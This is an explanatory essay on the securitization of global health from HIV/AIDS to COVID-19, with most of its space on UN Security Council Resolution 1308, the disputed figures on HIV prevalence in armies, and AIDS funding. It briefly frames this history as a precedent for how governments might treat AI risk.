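# Global health securitization from HIV/AIDS to COVID-19 as a precedent for AI

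## What it means to treat a disease as a security threat

Global health securitization is the process by which governments and international organisations came to regard infectious disease as a threat to national and international security as well as a health problem. The first major case was HIV/AIDS, which the UN Security Council discussed in 2000. Influenza, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19 followed. "Global health security" became the name of a policy field concerned with detecting and containing infectious diseases that could cross borders.

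The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, came to the idea late. As Kamradt-Scott (2015), in *Global Health Security and Its Discontents*, tells it, the United States and others argued for the security view first, parts of the WHO's secretariat resisted it, and the secretariat took up the language only in 2001. The main dates since then are these:

- 2000: The UN Security Council adopts Resolution 1308, on HIV/AIDS and peacekeeping.
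- 2001: The WHO secretariat uses the phrase "global health security" in a report to its member states.
- 2003: The United States begins PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief.
- 2005: WHO member states adopt the revised International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to events that may spread between countries.
- 2009: The WHO Director-General declares H1N1 influenza a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the first use of the formal alarm under the revised rules.
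- 2011: The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO member states, adopts a framework on sharing influenza viruses and vaccines, after a dispute in which Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu.
- 2014: President Barack Obama announces a US military command centre in Liberia to support the fight against Ebola.
- 2020: The WHO declares COVID-19 a PHEIC in January, and by March several heads of government speak of war.
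- 2023: The WHO ends the COVID-19 emergency.
- 2025–26: The World Health Assembly adopts the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 and leaves its annex on sharing pathogens and benefits for later talks, which are still unfinished in 2026.

People now compare artificial intelligence (AI) with this history because officials and researchers have begun to describe AI also as a danger to nations and to humanity. A widely signed 2023 statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If governments respond with emergency powers, monitoring and security budgets, past responses to disease offer some evidence of what such measures achieve and whom they benefit.

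### The parts of a security claim

The vocabulary for this process comes from *Security* (1998) by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, the central text of the Copenhagen School. At the end of the Cold War, security scholars disagreed over whether their subject covered only military force or also poverty, migration and the environment. Ole Wæver argued that once security includes other concerns besides defending the state, it soon covers all of politics. *Security* therefore asked how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. It described securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The book traced this process in five sectors, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, environmental, economic, societal and political. Health is not one of the five, and most of the work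 applying the theory to disease came later.

On this view, a disease can occupy one of three positions. It may lie outside public debate and be left to clinicians. It may become political, so that parties argue over how much to spend on it. Or it may become securitized, so that urgency replaces the argument over cost and proportion. Desecuritization is the move from emergency back to ordinary bargaining.

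*Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, uses France in March 2020 as one of several examples. President Emmanuel Macron declared the country "at war" with the new coronavirus. In the theory's terms, he was the securitizing actor, the person or body that presents an issue as a threat to survival. The virus was the threat. The referent object, meaning whatever the speaker claims is in danger, was the French people and, in Macron's words, "the Nation's cohesion". The audience, which had to accept the claim for exceptional measures to follow, was the public and, more formally, the parliament. The exceptional measure was a national lockdown, which confined healthy people to their homes.

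In the theory's terms, the speech alone was only a securitizing move. It became securitization when the audience accepted it, which audiences do not always do. The biology of the disease did not determine how governments framed it. Sweden faced the same virus, but its leaders largely avoided the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility.

This scheme draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that saying something can itself be an action. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not reporting on a marriage. Wæver argued that calling something a security problem works the same way. A leader who does so claims a special right to use whatever means will stop the danger, and the political situation changes if others grant that right.

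A claim that something is a security threat does not have to be true for securitization to succeed. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) opens with the case of George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction, which was false. A deadly disease can also go for decades without anybody in power calling it a security matter. The theory does not imply that a securitized disease is harmless. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and one can accept that and still ask who gained powers from the use of the word "war", and over whom.

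Facts still constrain the claim that a disease is a security threat. McInnes and Rushton, in *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory* (2013), found that the securitization of AIDS could be undermined. Wenham, in *The oversecuritization of global health* (2019), takes their work to show that an audience would accept the threat only if there was some real risk. That seems right, and it matters when using the theory to guide policy, because a false claim may win a vote but still has to hold up when better data arrive.

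The audience is the weakest part of the scheme. Buzan and colleagues hold that securitization succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim, but their test for acceptance is loose. The claim must resonate enough to make emergency measures possible, and Balzacq and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to assess resonance. One scholar proposed looking for a change in policy instead, but policies change by degrees. Audiences also disagree with one another. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public of the case for invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, which was the consent he needed. Consent can also come after the measures, as in France in 2020, where the lockdown began days before parliament voted for the emergency law. A resolution, a statute or a budget line is therefore firmer evidence that a disease has become a security matter than a speech, which shows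 only that someone tried to make it one.

Two other weaknesses limit how far to trust health studies that use this theory. Most rely on close reading of speeches, and Baele and Thomson complain that researchers rarely explain how they chose the speeches. Only a handful of projects have used quantitative methods. The theory also assumes that a country has normal politics to suspend and an audience able to refuse. Critics who work on Central Asia and China have asked what "exceptional" means where rulers do not need permission, and global health policy operates in many such places.

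### Threats and risks

The 1998 account describes one kind of security talk, in which an enemy is at the gate. Much of what health officials say is milder. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, adapt a scheme by Rhinard and colleagues that separates threat-based framing from risk-based framing, and both from normal politics. Influenza would look different under each:

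| Framing | What the speaker claims | What the claim justifies | Influenza as an illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based | Direct harm to something whose survival matters | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | A deadly strain is about to strike; close the border and seize vaccine stocks |
| Risk-based | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precaution, safety margins and stronger routine management | Crowded poultry markets and weak laboratories make a pandemic likelier; inspect the markets and fund the laboratories |
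| Normal politics | A problem that government can manage | Trade-offs against other goods | Flu vaccination competes with other items in the health budget |

Real speeches mix the language of risk with the language of threat. In September 2014 Obama called Ebola "a potential threat to global security if these countries break down", referring to the affected states of West Africa. The "if" frames Ebola as a risk, but the response he announced in the same speech, a command centre under a major general, treats it as a threat.

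Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that "risk" is the safer word, at least for their own subject, because risk management supports longer-lasting and more cooperative policy. The case is less clear in global health. McInnes and Roemer-Mahler, in *From security to risk* (2017), grant that talk of risk appears less divisive and more scientifically objective, but they argue that it is just as political. They say it directs policy toward catastrophes that may happen and away from illness that people already have, and favours technology over addressing the social and economic causes of disease. If they are right, a health ministry could stop using the language of war and still neglect existing diseases such as tuberculosis.

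### Whose security

Wenham traces how the referent object, the thing said to be threatened, has changed from one disease to the next. For HIV/AIDS it was armies, and through them the stability of states. Some African armies had reported infection rates as high as 50 per cent. For pandemic influenza it was the world's population, especially in the West, along with trade and travel. For Ebola in 2014, Obama spoke of fragile states recovering from war. The alarm over Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, concerned newborn children, because of an unproven link to a birth defect, and the coming Olympic Games in Brazil. The list of supposed health security threats has since grown to include counterfeit medicines, Brexit and salty school lunches, and Wenham fears that a label used so widely will no longer identify the emergencies that deserve it.

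Most of these claims are national, meaning that a government says its own state or people are in danger. Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing to protect is larger than a state, such as humanity, and many smaller security claims are grouped under one overarching threat. The two can coexist, but they justify different actions. A government that fears for its own citizens has reason to buy up vaccine and close its borders, while one that fears for humanity has reason to send vaccine to wherever the outbreak is. During the bird flu scare of the 2000s, rich governments described H5N1 as a global threat while signing advance contracts to secure drugs for their own populations.

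During talks in November 2007, the European Union tried to add "global health security" to a draft text on virus sharing. Several poorer countries, including Indonesia, India, Brazil and Thailand, refused. According to Kamradt-Scott, the phrase does not appear in the framework that governments finally agreed in 2011. In securitization theory, the EU's proposal was a securitizing move at the global level that an important part of its audience rejected.

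### Elbe's dilemma

The Copenhagen scholars generally did not think securitization was a good idea. They preferred desecuritization in the long run, because emergency talk leaves less room for democratic argument. Others replied that some emergencies are real, and Rita Floyd has tried to specify the conditions under which securitization would be morally right.

The classic analysis of AIDS as a security issue is Stefan Elbe's *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006). Elbe took neither side. He accepted that security language could bring the epidemic attention and money that humanitarian appeals had not, but argued that it also carries dangers its advocates had overlooked.

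It was reasonable to hope that treating a disease as a security threat would bring in money, because ministers of finance and defence listen to security arguments, and so do people who need funds. When Gagnon and Labonté interviewed British officials about a government strategy on global health, one recalled that academic researchers had begun to sit "at tables with four-star generals" and had found it easier to ask for research money once they were talking about things that might kill millions. This is one official's recollection about one country, but it fits the theory well. If the theory is right, AIDS spending should have risen after the security claim took hold, and the claim should be among the reasons donors acted, since a rise brought about by humanitarian or religious campaigners would not support the theory.

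The first danger, Elbe argues, is that security language moves control of the response from civil society to military and intelligence organisations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV. An army, for example, can order a blood test and act on the result without waiting for patients to come forward, as a clinic must. Evidence for this prediction would be soldiers or intelligence agencies in charge of AIDS programmes, compulsory testing, or new restrictions on people with the virus.

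A second danger follows from what Elbe calls the "threat-defense" logic. A donor who pays because an epidemic endangers its own interests has a reason to stop paying when the danger recedes, and to neglect countries where it has little at stake. A state can use the same logic to rank lives. If AIDS matters because it weakens the state, the patients who matter most are those the state relies on, and scarce treatment can go to officers and officials before farmers and sex workers. To check for these effects, one would look at how states allocated medicine and how donors divided aid among countries.

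The last danger Elbe identifies is social. Describing HIV as an overwhelming threat works against activists, who had worked for years to have it seen as an illness people live with. This prediction is harder to test than the others because stigma has many causes and surveys of it are patchy.

The security label brings both the benefits and the dangers. An advocate cannot easily call AIDS a threat to the state when asking for money and then ask the state to treat patients as though it were not one. Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not resolve this dilemma, but that policymakers and activists who knew about it could at least reduce some of the harm. Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* (2008), consider a stricter rule that would reserve the label for fast-spreading pathogens, because it may lead states to suspend ordinary rights. HIV would be hard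 to include under that rule, since it can take years to make a person ill.

Elbe wrote about people with AIDS, while other critics, whose work Kamradt-Scott surveys, worried about people with other diseases. They expected acute outbreaks that could reach rich countries to take a disproportionate share of resources, drawing them away from endemic diseases, which are constantly present in a population, as malaria is in much of Africa. Proving that this happened would require evidence that money, staff or attention for endemic diseases fell because spending on outbreaks rose, not just a gap between the two budgets.

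## How HIV/AIDS reached the UN Security Council in 2000

AIDS came before the Security Council because a few American officials wanted it there. US intelligence agencies had already followed AIDS in Africa for years. Feldbaum's doctoral thesis, *The HIV/AIDS–National Security Nexus* (2009), which draws on 27 interviews, describes a 1987 intelligence estimate and a 1991 memorandum, neither of which did much to raise the disease's political standing. At the end of the 1990s, better data became available and some officials saw a use for it.

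The numbers came from UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on AIDS, which began publishing yearly global estimates in 1998. That year it also issued a report on AIDS in armies. Stuart Kingma, who wrote the report, told Feldbaum that he had noticed the political value of linking AIDS to national security but that his concern was public health. Soldiers were at high risk and civilian aid programmes ignored them. By 1999 Peter Piot, head of UNAIDS, was making the security argument himself. He said that in some African countries more than half of all soldiers reportedly had HIV, and that this was a national security problem.

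In Washington, Ken Bernard, a public health doctor, patiently advocated for the argument. In 1998 he joined the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, as the first person there to hold a post devoted to health. For six months he had almost nothing to do, and colleagues mistook him for the house physician, so he had "MD" removed from his business card. Bernard hoped that treating global health as a security issue would bring it money, and he pressed the intelligence officer David Gordon to finish a long-delayed study of infectious disease.

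The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, finished that study in 1999 and released an unclassified version in January 2000. Its analysts wrote that infectious diseases would "complicate U.S. and global security over the next 20 years". Gordon deliberately kept this judgement mild and avoided saying where a health issue becomes a security issue, because the agencies would never have agreed on the line.

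In April 2000 the *Washington Post* reported that the Clinton administration had formally designated AIDS a threat to national security. It had not, and the president's press secretary said so when reporters asked. But activists were heckling Vice-President Al Gore's presidential campaign over the price of AIDS drugs in Africa, so the administration could not risk playing the disease down and let the claim stand. Feldbaum concludes that the newspaper article, more than the intelligence study, made AIDS a security issue in US policy. If he is right, the case fits the Copenhagen scheme badly, because the White House accepted a security claim that the scheme would expect it to make.

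### Holbrooke's campaign

Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador to the UN, toured southern Africa in December 1999. In Lusaka, Zambia, he met orphans who would sleep in the streets that night. On the flight home he telephoned Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, and told him that the Security Council had to meet on AIDS. According to Senator Russ Feingold, who was travelling with Holbrooke, Annan answered that this was impossible because AIDS was not a security issue. Holbrooke went ahead anyway. He had influence over the agenda because the United States would hold the Council's rotating presidency in January 2000.

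Feldbaum thinks the tour moved Holbrooke, who also believed the Council was the only UN body that got things done. He also had other reasons. The United States owed the UN almost a billion dollars, and his main task in New York was to persuade the other members to let the United States pay a smaller share of the budget. African governments had many of the votes he needed. R. P. Eddy, who ran the AIDS campaign for him, told Feldbaum that "our number one objective was not HIV". Holbrooke also stood a good chance of becoming secretary of state if Gore won the election, and chairing a session on AIDS would help Gore with the activists. Holbrooke does not seem to have based his decision on strong evidence that AIDS endangered international security.

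Many people doubted that the Council was the right body. Bill Wood, the State Department's expert on the UN, told Eddy that the UN Charter confines the Council to threats to peace and security and that HIV was not one. Eddy held that "this is a security issue because we say it is", which is close to Buzan and colleagues' general view of security issues. African military attachés had told him in private that the virus was wrecking their forces, but they turned on him when he made the same case in front of the other member states. They could hardly stay silent while an American official called their countries unstable, and some accused the United States of paternalism. Among the Council's permanent members, France, China and Russia were opposed, and Britain's support was tepid.

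Peacekeeping gave Holbrooke a way round the opposition. The Council authorises peacekeeping missions, so it can consider whether the troops carry a virus to the people they protect. Eddy later told Feldbaum that this link was "overblown", because very few peacekeepers had caught HIV on missions.

On 10 January 2000 Gore opened the first meeting at which the Council discussed a health issue as a threat to peace and security. More than 40 speakers addressed the meeting over more than seven hours, according to the United Nations press release *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000). Gore called AIDS "a security threat of the greatest magnitude". According to the UN Security Council's official record, *Security Council 4087th meeting* (2000), he also asked for a new definition of security, with AIDS as the precedent, that would include the environment, drugs,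 corruption and terrorism.

Annan, who had doubted that AIDS belonged before the Security Council, gave the fuller causal argument. He said AIDS had killed about ten times as many people in Africa in the previous year as armed conflict. It was killing health workers, teachers and members of the governing elite, and the resulting social and economic crises threatened political stability. In countries that were already unstable, this would lead to more conflict, which would spread the virus further. Although he mostly warned about AIDS causing conflict, he asked the Council to stop wars from spreading AIDS and obstructing the people fighting it, and acting on conflict was already the Council's work.

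Namibia's representative said outright that AIDS was not within the Council's purview. In *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System*, Rushton (2009) found from the transcripts that the Chinese and Russian delegates sat through the morning and afternoon sessions without speaking.

On 28 February the Economic and Social Council, the UN organ that deals with development, took up the issues from the January debate, as the United Nations' *Provisional summary record of the 4th meeting* (2000) shows. It had a better claim to the subject than the Security Council. UNAIDS reported to the Security Council in July. In the record of that session, the UN Security Council's *Security Council 4172nd meeting* (2000), Piot lists what had happened since January. A working group of humanitarian agencies had endorsed an action plan in May, UNAIDS had set up a unit for AIDS in emergencies in June, and its staff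 were discussing condoms and training for troops with the UN's Department of Peacekeeping Operations. This work was useful and required no exceptional powers.

### What the Council adopted

Eddy's first draft of a resolution declared AIDS a threat to peace and security. When that failed, he tried calling it a threat to the peace and security of Africa, but the African states refused. He joked to Feldbaum that the text had become so weak it might as well have noted that some people sometimes think HIV is an issue.

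Britain, the closest American ally on the Council, had doubts until the end. Rushton obtained the telegrams between London and the British mission in New York under the Freedom of Information Act. On 13 July, four days before the vote, the Foreign Office wrote that the draft "does not obviously fall within the Security Council's competence", and told the mission to keep supporting the Americans while shortening the text. The mission later reported that many countries that supply troops to the UN opposed the resolution. On 15 July the draft still contained the Council's usual formula for keeping a subject on its agenda, that it "decides to remain actively seized of the matter", but the resolution adopted two days later did not.

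The Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1308* on 17 July 2000. In the preamble, the Council made the broad claim that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". This language is conditional and risk-based, and does not specify whose stability is at risk. The Council also emphasised the roles of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council in addressing AIDS, which answered the complaint that it was taking over other bodies' work.

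The operative part, where the Council says what should happen, has six paragraphs:

| Paragraph | What the Council does | Addressee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expresses concern | None | Possible damage to the health of peacekeepers and support staff |
| 2 | Encourages | Member states | Long-term strategies for education, prevention, voluntary and confidential testing and counselling, and treatment of their personnel |
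| 3 | Requests | The Secretary-General | Training on HIV prevention before and during deployment |
| 4 | Encourages | Interested member states | Cooperation on the same measures for troops bound for missions |
| 5 | Encourages | UNAIDS | Better profiles of what each country does about HIV |
| 6 | Expresses keen interest | UN bodies, member states, industry and others | More discussion, including on access to treatment |

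The resolution did not require any government to do anything. Its only request was to the Secretary-General, for training. The Council says "decides" or "demands" when it means to bind states, as Rushton points out, and it used neither word here. He also quotes Michael Wood, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, who warned that preambles serve as "a dumping ground for proposals that are not acceptable in the operative paragraphs". If that happened in July 2000, the sentence about stability is evidence of what the Americans wanted and the other members would not accept in the operative paragraphs.

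The resolution deliberately stressed voluntary testing and left out the compulsory testing that Elbe would later worry about. Holbrooke told the Council that the UN had to respect member states' sovereignty and could not make them test their troops, though he urged them to test more. Piot argued that testing without consent drives an epidemic underground. Some governments still demanded compulsory testing. In 2001 Eritrea asked the Council to test the peacekeepers on its border with Ethiopia and exclude those with HIV, and the Council refused. In 2004 Sudan announced an "AIDS-free policy" for African Union troops in Darfur. Bazergan, the peacekeeping department's AIDS adviser, thought such demands were partly a genuine concern and partly a tactic used by governments that did not want the troops.

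Six months after the vote, the department had done little. Holbrooke complained to the press, and on 19 January 2001, the morning of the Council's next open meeting on the subject, the department signed an agreement with UNAIDS. He was still dissatisfied and doubted that the UN was spending even $500,000 a year to protect its peacekeepers from HIV. By 2005 the major missions had full-time AIDS advisers, and troops received awareness cards, condoms and the offer of a free test. But the UN could not find out how many of its peacekeepers had the virus, because none of the governments that tested their troops shared the results.

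### The claims about armies and states

The belief that soldiers have several times the civilian rate of HIV infection goes back to the 1998 UNAIDS report on armies. The widely cited sentence in that report was about sexually transmitted diseases in general. It gave the rate among soldiers as two to five times the civilian rate in peacetime, and up to 50 times or more in wartime. Kingma told Feldbaum that the figures came from American experience in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and from a 1995 survey that included estimates for the armies of Zimbabwe and some other countries. Later writers presented the sentence as a claim about HIV, including Feldbaum, who quotes it correctly in one chapter but misstates it in the next.

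Applying the fivefold ratio to HIV in southern Africa should have raised doubts. Piot told the Council in July 2000 that more than a tenth of adults had the virus in 16 African countries. At five times the adult rate, more than half the soldiers in those countries would be infected, and where a fifth of adults had the virus, every soldier would be.

The other source was a table in the American intelligence study, which gave ranges for HIV prevalence in seven African armies. The highest were 40 to 60 per cent in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, followed by 15 to 30 per cent in Tanzania. The figures came from a classified report by the US armed forces' medical intelligence centre, so nobody outside government could see how the centre had produced them. Researchers still cited them for years because they had no other figures.

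In 2005 UNAIDS commissioned Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins of the London School of Economics to review the evidence. In a scathing report, which Rushton quotes at length, they wrote that authors had recycled statistics on high military infection rates "from one secondary source to another", and that much of the literature consisted of "factoids", which they defined as soft opinions that had hardened into facts.

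In a 2006 article on African armies, which Feldbaum summarises, Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae argued that new recruits have low rates of HIV, probably lower than civilians of the same age, while soldiers with long service are likely to have higher rates than comparable civilians. De Waal thought that the old ratio of military to civilian rates might have held early in the epidemic, when 2 to 5 per cent of adults were infected, but had stopped holding as the civilian rate rose. Feldbaum and colleagues, also writing in 2006, put military rates at or slightly above civilian ones. The head of the US military's HIV programme for foreign armies said that no army in Africa had much more than a third of its soldiers infected.

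The evidence for these corrections is also thin. Whiteside and his co-authors said they had relied on limited military data, extrapolation and "epidemiological logic". Carlton Fulford, an American general, said he had no faith in the figure of about 8 per cent for Nigeria because Nigeria did not test its troops. In 2004, a South African newspaper reported that 89 per cent of soldiers who volunteered for a test had HIV, though the numbers it printed, 947 out of 1,089, come to 87 per cent. These soldiers did not represent the whole military, because they had gone to an HIV clinic and already knew or suspected that they were infected. The South African military's own figure was 20 to 25 per cent. So the claim of a general two-to-fivefold excess was wrong for southern Africa by 2005, though nobody knows the true rates with much precision.

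A high infection rate did not necessarily mean that an army could no longer function. The American analysts conceded that they could not directly link HIV rates to fighting performance, though they expected readiness to suffer. Martin Rupiya, a former member of the Zimbabwean armed forces, told Feldbaum that talk of "hollowed out" armies was exaggerated. Many armies rejected recruits with HIV, moved infected soldiers to other duties and ran better prevention programmes than the civilian ministries did. HIV still caused serious losses among officers. In 2004, China reportedly sent home a third of the Zimbabwean officers who had come for advanced training, because they had HIV.

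The claim that AIDS would bring down states had the least evidence behind it. The American analysts relied on the State Failure Task Force, a group of scholars whose study had found that countries with high infant mortality were more prone to political crises. Infectious disease causes many infant deaths, so the analysts inferred that disease contributes to crises. The scholars had explicitly ruled out that inference. They used infant mortality as a measure of general living conditions and wrote that they were certain infant deaths did not directly cause the crises. An intelligence officer who worked on the American study told Feldbaum that there was "no smoking gun but the logic is there".

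On the day the Council adopted the resolution, Malawi's ambassador to the UN objected that the countries with the most AIDS, which he listed as Malawi, Botswana, Zimbabwe and South Africa, had been free of conflict for a decade or two. Zimbabwe slid into crisis soon afterwards, but land seizures and hyperinflation explain that better than AIDS does. In 2009 the AIDS, Security and Conflict Initiative, a research programme run by the Social Science Research Council in New York and the Clingendael Institute in The Hague, reported that the feared collapse of states had not happened and that soldiers did not always have higher HIV rates than civilians. A defender of the resolution could fairly reply that the Council's members had only said "if unchecked", and that treatment had begun to check the epidemic by then, so the weakest form of the prediction can never be tested. The stronger predictions,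 which speakers used to get the subject onto the agenda, were mostly wrong.

Holbrooke visited the UN mission in Cambodia in 1992 and was disturbed enough to write to its leaders about troops spreading HIV. His suspicion was reasonable, since the troops were far from home and richer than the people around them. But Cambodia did not complete its first round of HIV monitoring until 1995, after the mission had left, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. Elsewhere, too, war usually destroys the health records that researchers would need. Peacekeepers have probably infected people in several countries, but we don't know whether they changed the course of any national epidemic. Feldbaum thinks the greater damage is to local people's trust in the missions.

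### Whether AIDS was ever securitized

Most accounts treat Resolution 1308 as the moment when AIDS became a security issue. Piot said in 2005 that the Council had "transformed how the world views AIDS", and Elbe called its meetings a watershed. Despite what he found out about the bargaining, Feldbaum also concludes that Holbrooke's team succeeded in securitizing the disease at the Council.

Rushton disagrees, and argues in a conference draft that the Council's vote for the resolution does not show that its members believed the claim. No permanent member would have wanted to veto a text about a disaster on this scale, and the United States had a great deal of influence. The vote did not lead to emergency measures by the Council, which returned to AIDS in 2001, 2003 and 2005 and then stopped. When heads of state and government met in the Council in September 2007 to discuss peace and security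 in Africa, nobody mentioned the epidemic. Rushton believes that Barnett and Prins's report, a careful review of the evidence paid for by UNAIDS, helped to push the subject off the agenda.

He also looked at how other parts of the UN talked about AIDS. He counted terms in the global AIDS reports that UNAIDS and the WHO publish every two years, leaving out phrases such as "food security" and "human security" and uses of "development" that had nothing to do with poor countries' economies:

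| Report | National or international security | Development | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2000 | 4 | 31 | 9 |
| 2002 | 10 | 66 | 61 |
| 2004 | 3 | 103 | 57 |
| 2006 | 5 | 132 | 46 |
| 2008 | 4 | 80 | 44 |

The gap is very wide, though Rushton does not offer the counts as proof and they are not adjusted for the length of the reports. The main source for the security claims in the 2000 report was the Security Council, whose members had heard many of those claims from Piot.

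His stronger evidence comes from the General Assembly's special session on AIDS in June 2001, less than a year after the resolution, at which 182 states spoke. Only 32 of them mentioned national or international security, mostly in a sentence or so, and none said that AIDS endangered its own stability. Apart from Norway and Bangladesh, hardly any state mentioned soldiers or peacekeepers. Almost every speaker described AIDS as a threat to economic development. Governments with severe epidemics wanted money, medicines and debt relief, and had good reason not to tell investors and rivals that their states were about to collapse.

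Rushton's standard is arguably too strict, since Buzan and colleagues' test requires only that emergency measures become possible. The German health minister told the special session that new international cooperation on AIDS had become possible only once people recognised AIDS as a matter of development, economic "and even security policy". That is one minister's opinion, but it suggests that the security argument influenced people who never repeated it.

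Rushton seems to me to have the better case about the Council, and much of the best evidence for it is in Feldbaum's thesis. The members declined to call AIDS a threat to the world, and then a threat to Africa, and agreed to a text about the health of peacekeepers. McInnes and Rushton later argued similarly that AIDS had been only partly securitized. In Washington, by contrast, the Bush administration dismissed the security argument when it took office in 2001 but adopted it about a year later, after Secretary of State Colin Powell had taken up the cause. Feldbaum found no other donor government, and no badly affected state, that had formally framed AIDS in this way, although he left open the case of Botswana. A British aid official called the links between AIDS and security "a bit unrealistic".

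The Council returned to the subject on 7 June 2011, when it adopted Resolution 1983, its second on HIV. In the preamble, members again linked the epidemic to the stability of societies, and this time also to their development and progress. In the operative part, they asked the Secretary-General to build HIV prevention, treatment, care and support into peacekeeping missions, and they paid much more attention than in 2000 to women, girls and sexual violence in war. Eleven years after Gore's speech, the Council's practical interest in AIDS was still in peacekeeping, the focus Holbrooke's team had settled on to get past the opposition.

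## Money for AIDS: how much the security argument raised and how long it lasted

Resolution 1308 provided no money, but spending on AIDS in poorer countries was already rising and soon rose much faster. UNAIDS has the widest count, which includes spending by donors, private givers and the governments of affected countries. According to its *Financing the response to AIDS* (2006), annual spending in low- and middle-income countries rose from $300 million in 1996 to $8.3 billion in 2005.

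A narrower count covers only what donor governments pay out, directly or through international funds. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, compiles it with UNAIDS. By this count, donor governments paid out $1.2 billion in 2002 and $7.7 billion in 2008 (KFF 2013).

Two institutions handled much of the new money. Donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002 to pool their contributions and make grants to countries. The American government started its own programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. PEPFAR concentrated at first on 15 countries and spent $570 million there in 2004, according to GreenFacts, a site that summarises official reports.

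| Year | Donor governments' payments ($bn) | All sources ($bn) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | – | 0.3 | UNAIDS starts work |
| 2001 | – | about 1.6 | UN General Assembly holds a special session on AIDS |
| 2002 | 1.2 | – | Donors found the Global Fund |
| 2003 | 1.6 | – | PEPFAR begins |
| 2004 | 2.8 | – | |
| 2005 | 3.5 | 8.3 | |
| 2006 | 3.9 | – | |
| 2007 | 4.9 | – | |
| 2008 | 7.7 | – | |
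| 2009 | 7.6 | – | Financial crisis squeezes aid budgets |
| 2010 | 6.9 | – | |
| 2024 | 8.3 | 18.7 | |
| 2025 | 6.2 | 17.6 | The United States freezes foreign aid and closes its aid agency |

The figures for donor government payments are not adjusted for inflation, so the $6.2 billion paid in 2025 bought much less than the same sum would have in 2007. The all-source figures for 2024 and 2025 are in constant 2024 dollars, so they are hard to compare with the early ones.

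Estimates in *Potential for additional government spending on HIV/AIDS*, a modelling study of 137 countries, imply that aid supplied about half of the increase in HIV/AIDS spending between 2000 and 2016. In those estimates, total spending rose from $4.0 billion to $19.9 billion, and the share from aid rose from 33 to 46 per cent. The rest of the increase came mostly from governments and patients in the affected countries, and few of those governments had described AIDS as a security threat.

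### What the security argument can claim

Feldbaum believes the American intelligence study and the Security Council's meetings "contributed to a massive increase" in international funding. The timing is consistent with this claim. According to UNAIDS (2006), the yearly total rose by an average of $266 million a year between 1996 and 2001 and $1.7 billion a year from 2001 to 2004.

It is hard to credit the security argument with the rise because almost everything else that might explain it happened at about the same time. Campaigners in the United States and South Africa had made the price of AIDS drugs a public scandal. Indian manufacturers began to offer generic versions for a small fraction of the branded price, which made treating large numbers of Africans look affordable. In the Millennium Declaration of September 2000, governments promised to halt the spread of HIV. American evangelicals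 took up the cause soon afterwards. Senator Jesse Helms, who had opposed both foreign aid and AIDS spending for years, changed his mind in 2002 after Christian relief workers and the singer Bono lobbied him. UNAIDS dates the acceleration from the General Assembly's special session in June 2001, where few speakers mentioned security.

Dates alone cannot show how much money the security argument raised, so AIDS has to be compared with other diseases. Nobody took malaria or tuberculosis to the Security Council in 2000, yet aid for both also grew very fast. According to *Evolution and patterns of global health financing 1995–2014*, total health aid grew by 4.6 per cent a year in the 1990s and 11.3 per cent a year in the next decade, and aid for AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis grew fastest. This suggests that a general boom in aid raised funding for all three. The comparison probably understates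 the effect of the AIDS campaign, though, because malaria and tuberculosis also received money from the Global Fund, which donors might never have founded without AIDS.

A comparison among donors is also inconclusive. The United States is the only donor government known to have formally made the security argument, so if the argument drove giving, the United States should have given the most. In absolute terms it did, providing 49 per cent of all donor money for AIDS in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), which advises the US Congress. But the American economy is also the largest, and KFF ranked the United States fourth in 2008, behind Britain and Ireland among others, on a measure that appears to adjust for the size of the economy.

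PEPFAR's choice of countries counts against the idea that strategic calculation decided where the money went. In 2002 American intelligence analysts described a "next wave" of the epidemic in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China, large countries whose stability mattered to Washington. PEPFAR's focus countries included Nigeria and Ethiopia but not Russia, India or China, the three with nuclear weapons. Most of the other focus countries were in eastern and southern Africa, where millions of people were already ill. A government that wanted to treat the sick would have chosen much the same list. The absence of Russia and China is weak evidence about motive, however, because they were unlikely to let American officials run their AIDS clinics.

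Colin Powell, then secretary of state, made the security case in its strongest form at the UN special session on AIDS in 2001, when he told delegates, "I know of no enemy in war more insidious or vicious than AIDS." President George W. Bush made a moral case when he announced PEPFAR in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. He told Congress that troops and alliances made the world safer and that a blessed country also had a calling to make it better, giving the fight against AIDS in Africa as his example. He called the plan "a work of mercy" and said that cheaper drugs had put it within reach.

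Congress gave the security argument more space in the law it passed that spring. In the opening findings, it called AIDS a serious security issue for the international community and repeated Holbrooke's claims of 2000 about unstable states and peacekeepers almost unchanged. But the spending rules had little to do with these claims. Congress directed most of the money to treatment and reserved shares for orphans and for programmes promoting abstinence until marriage, which religious conservatives had wanted.

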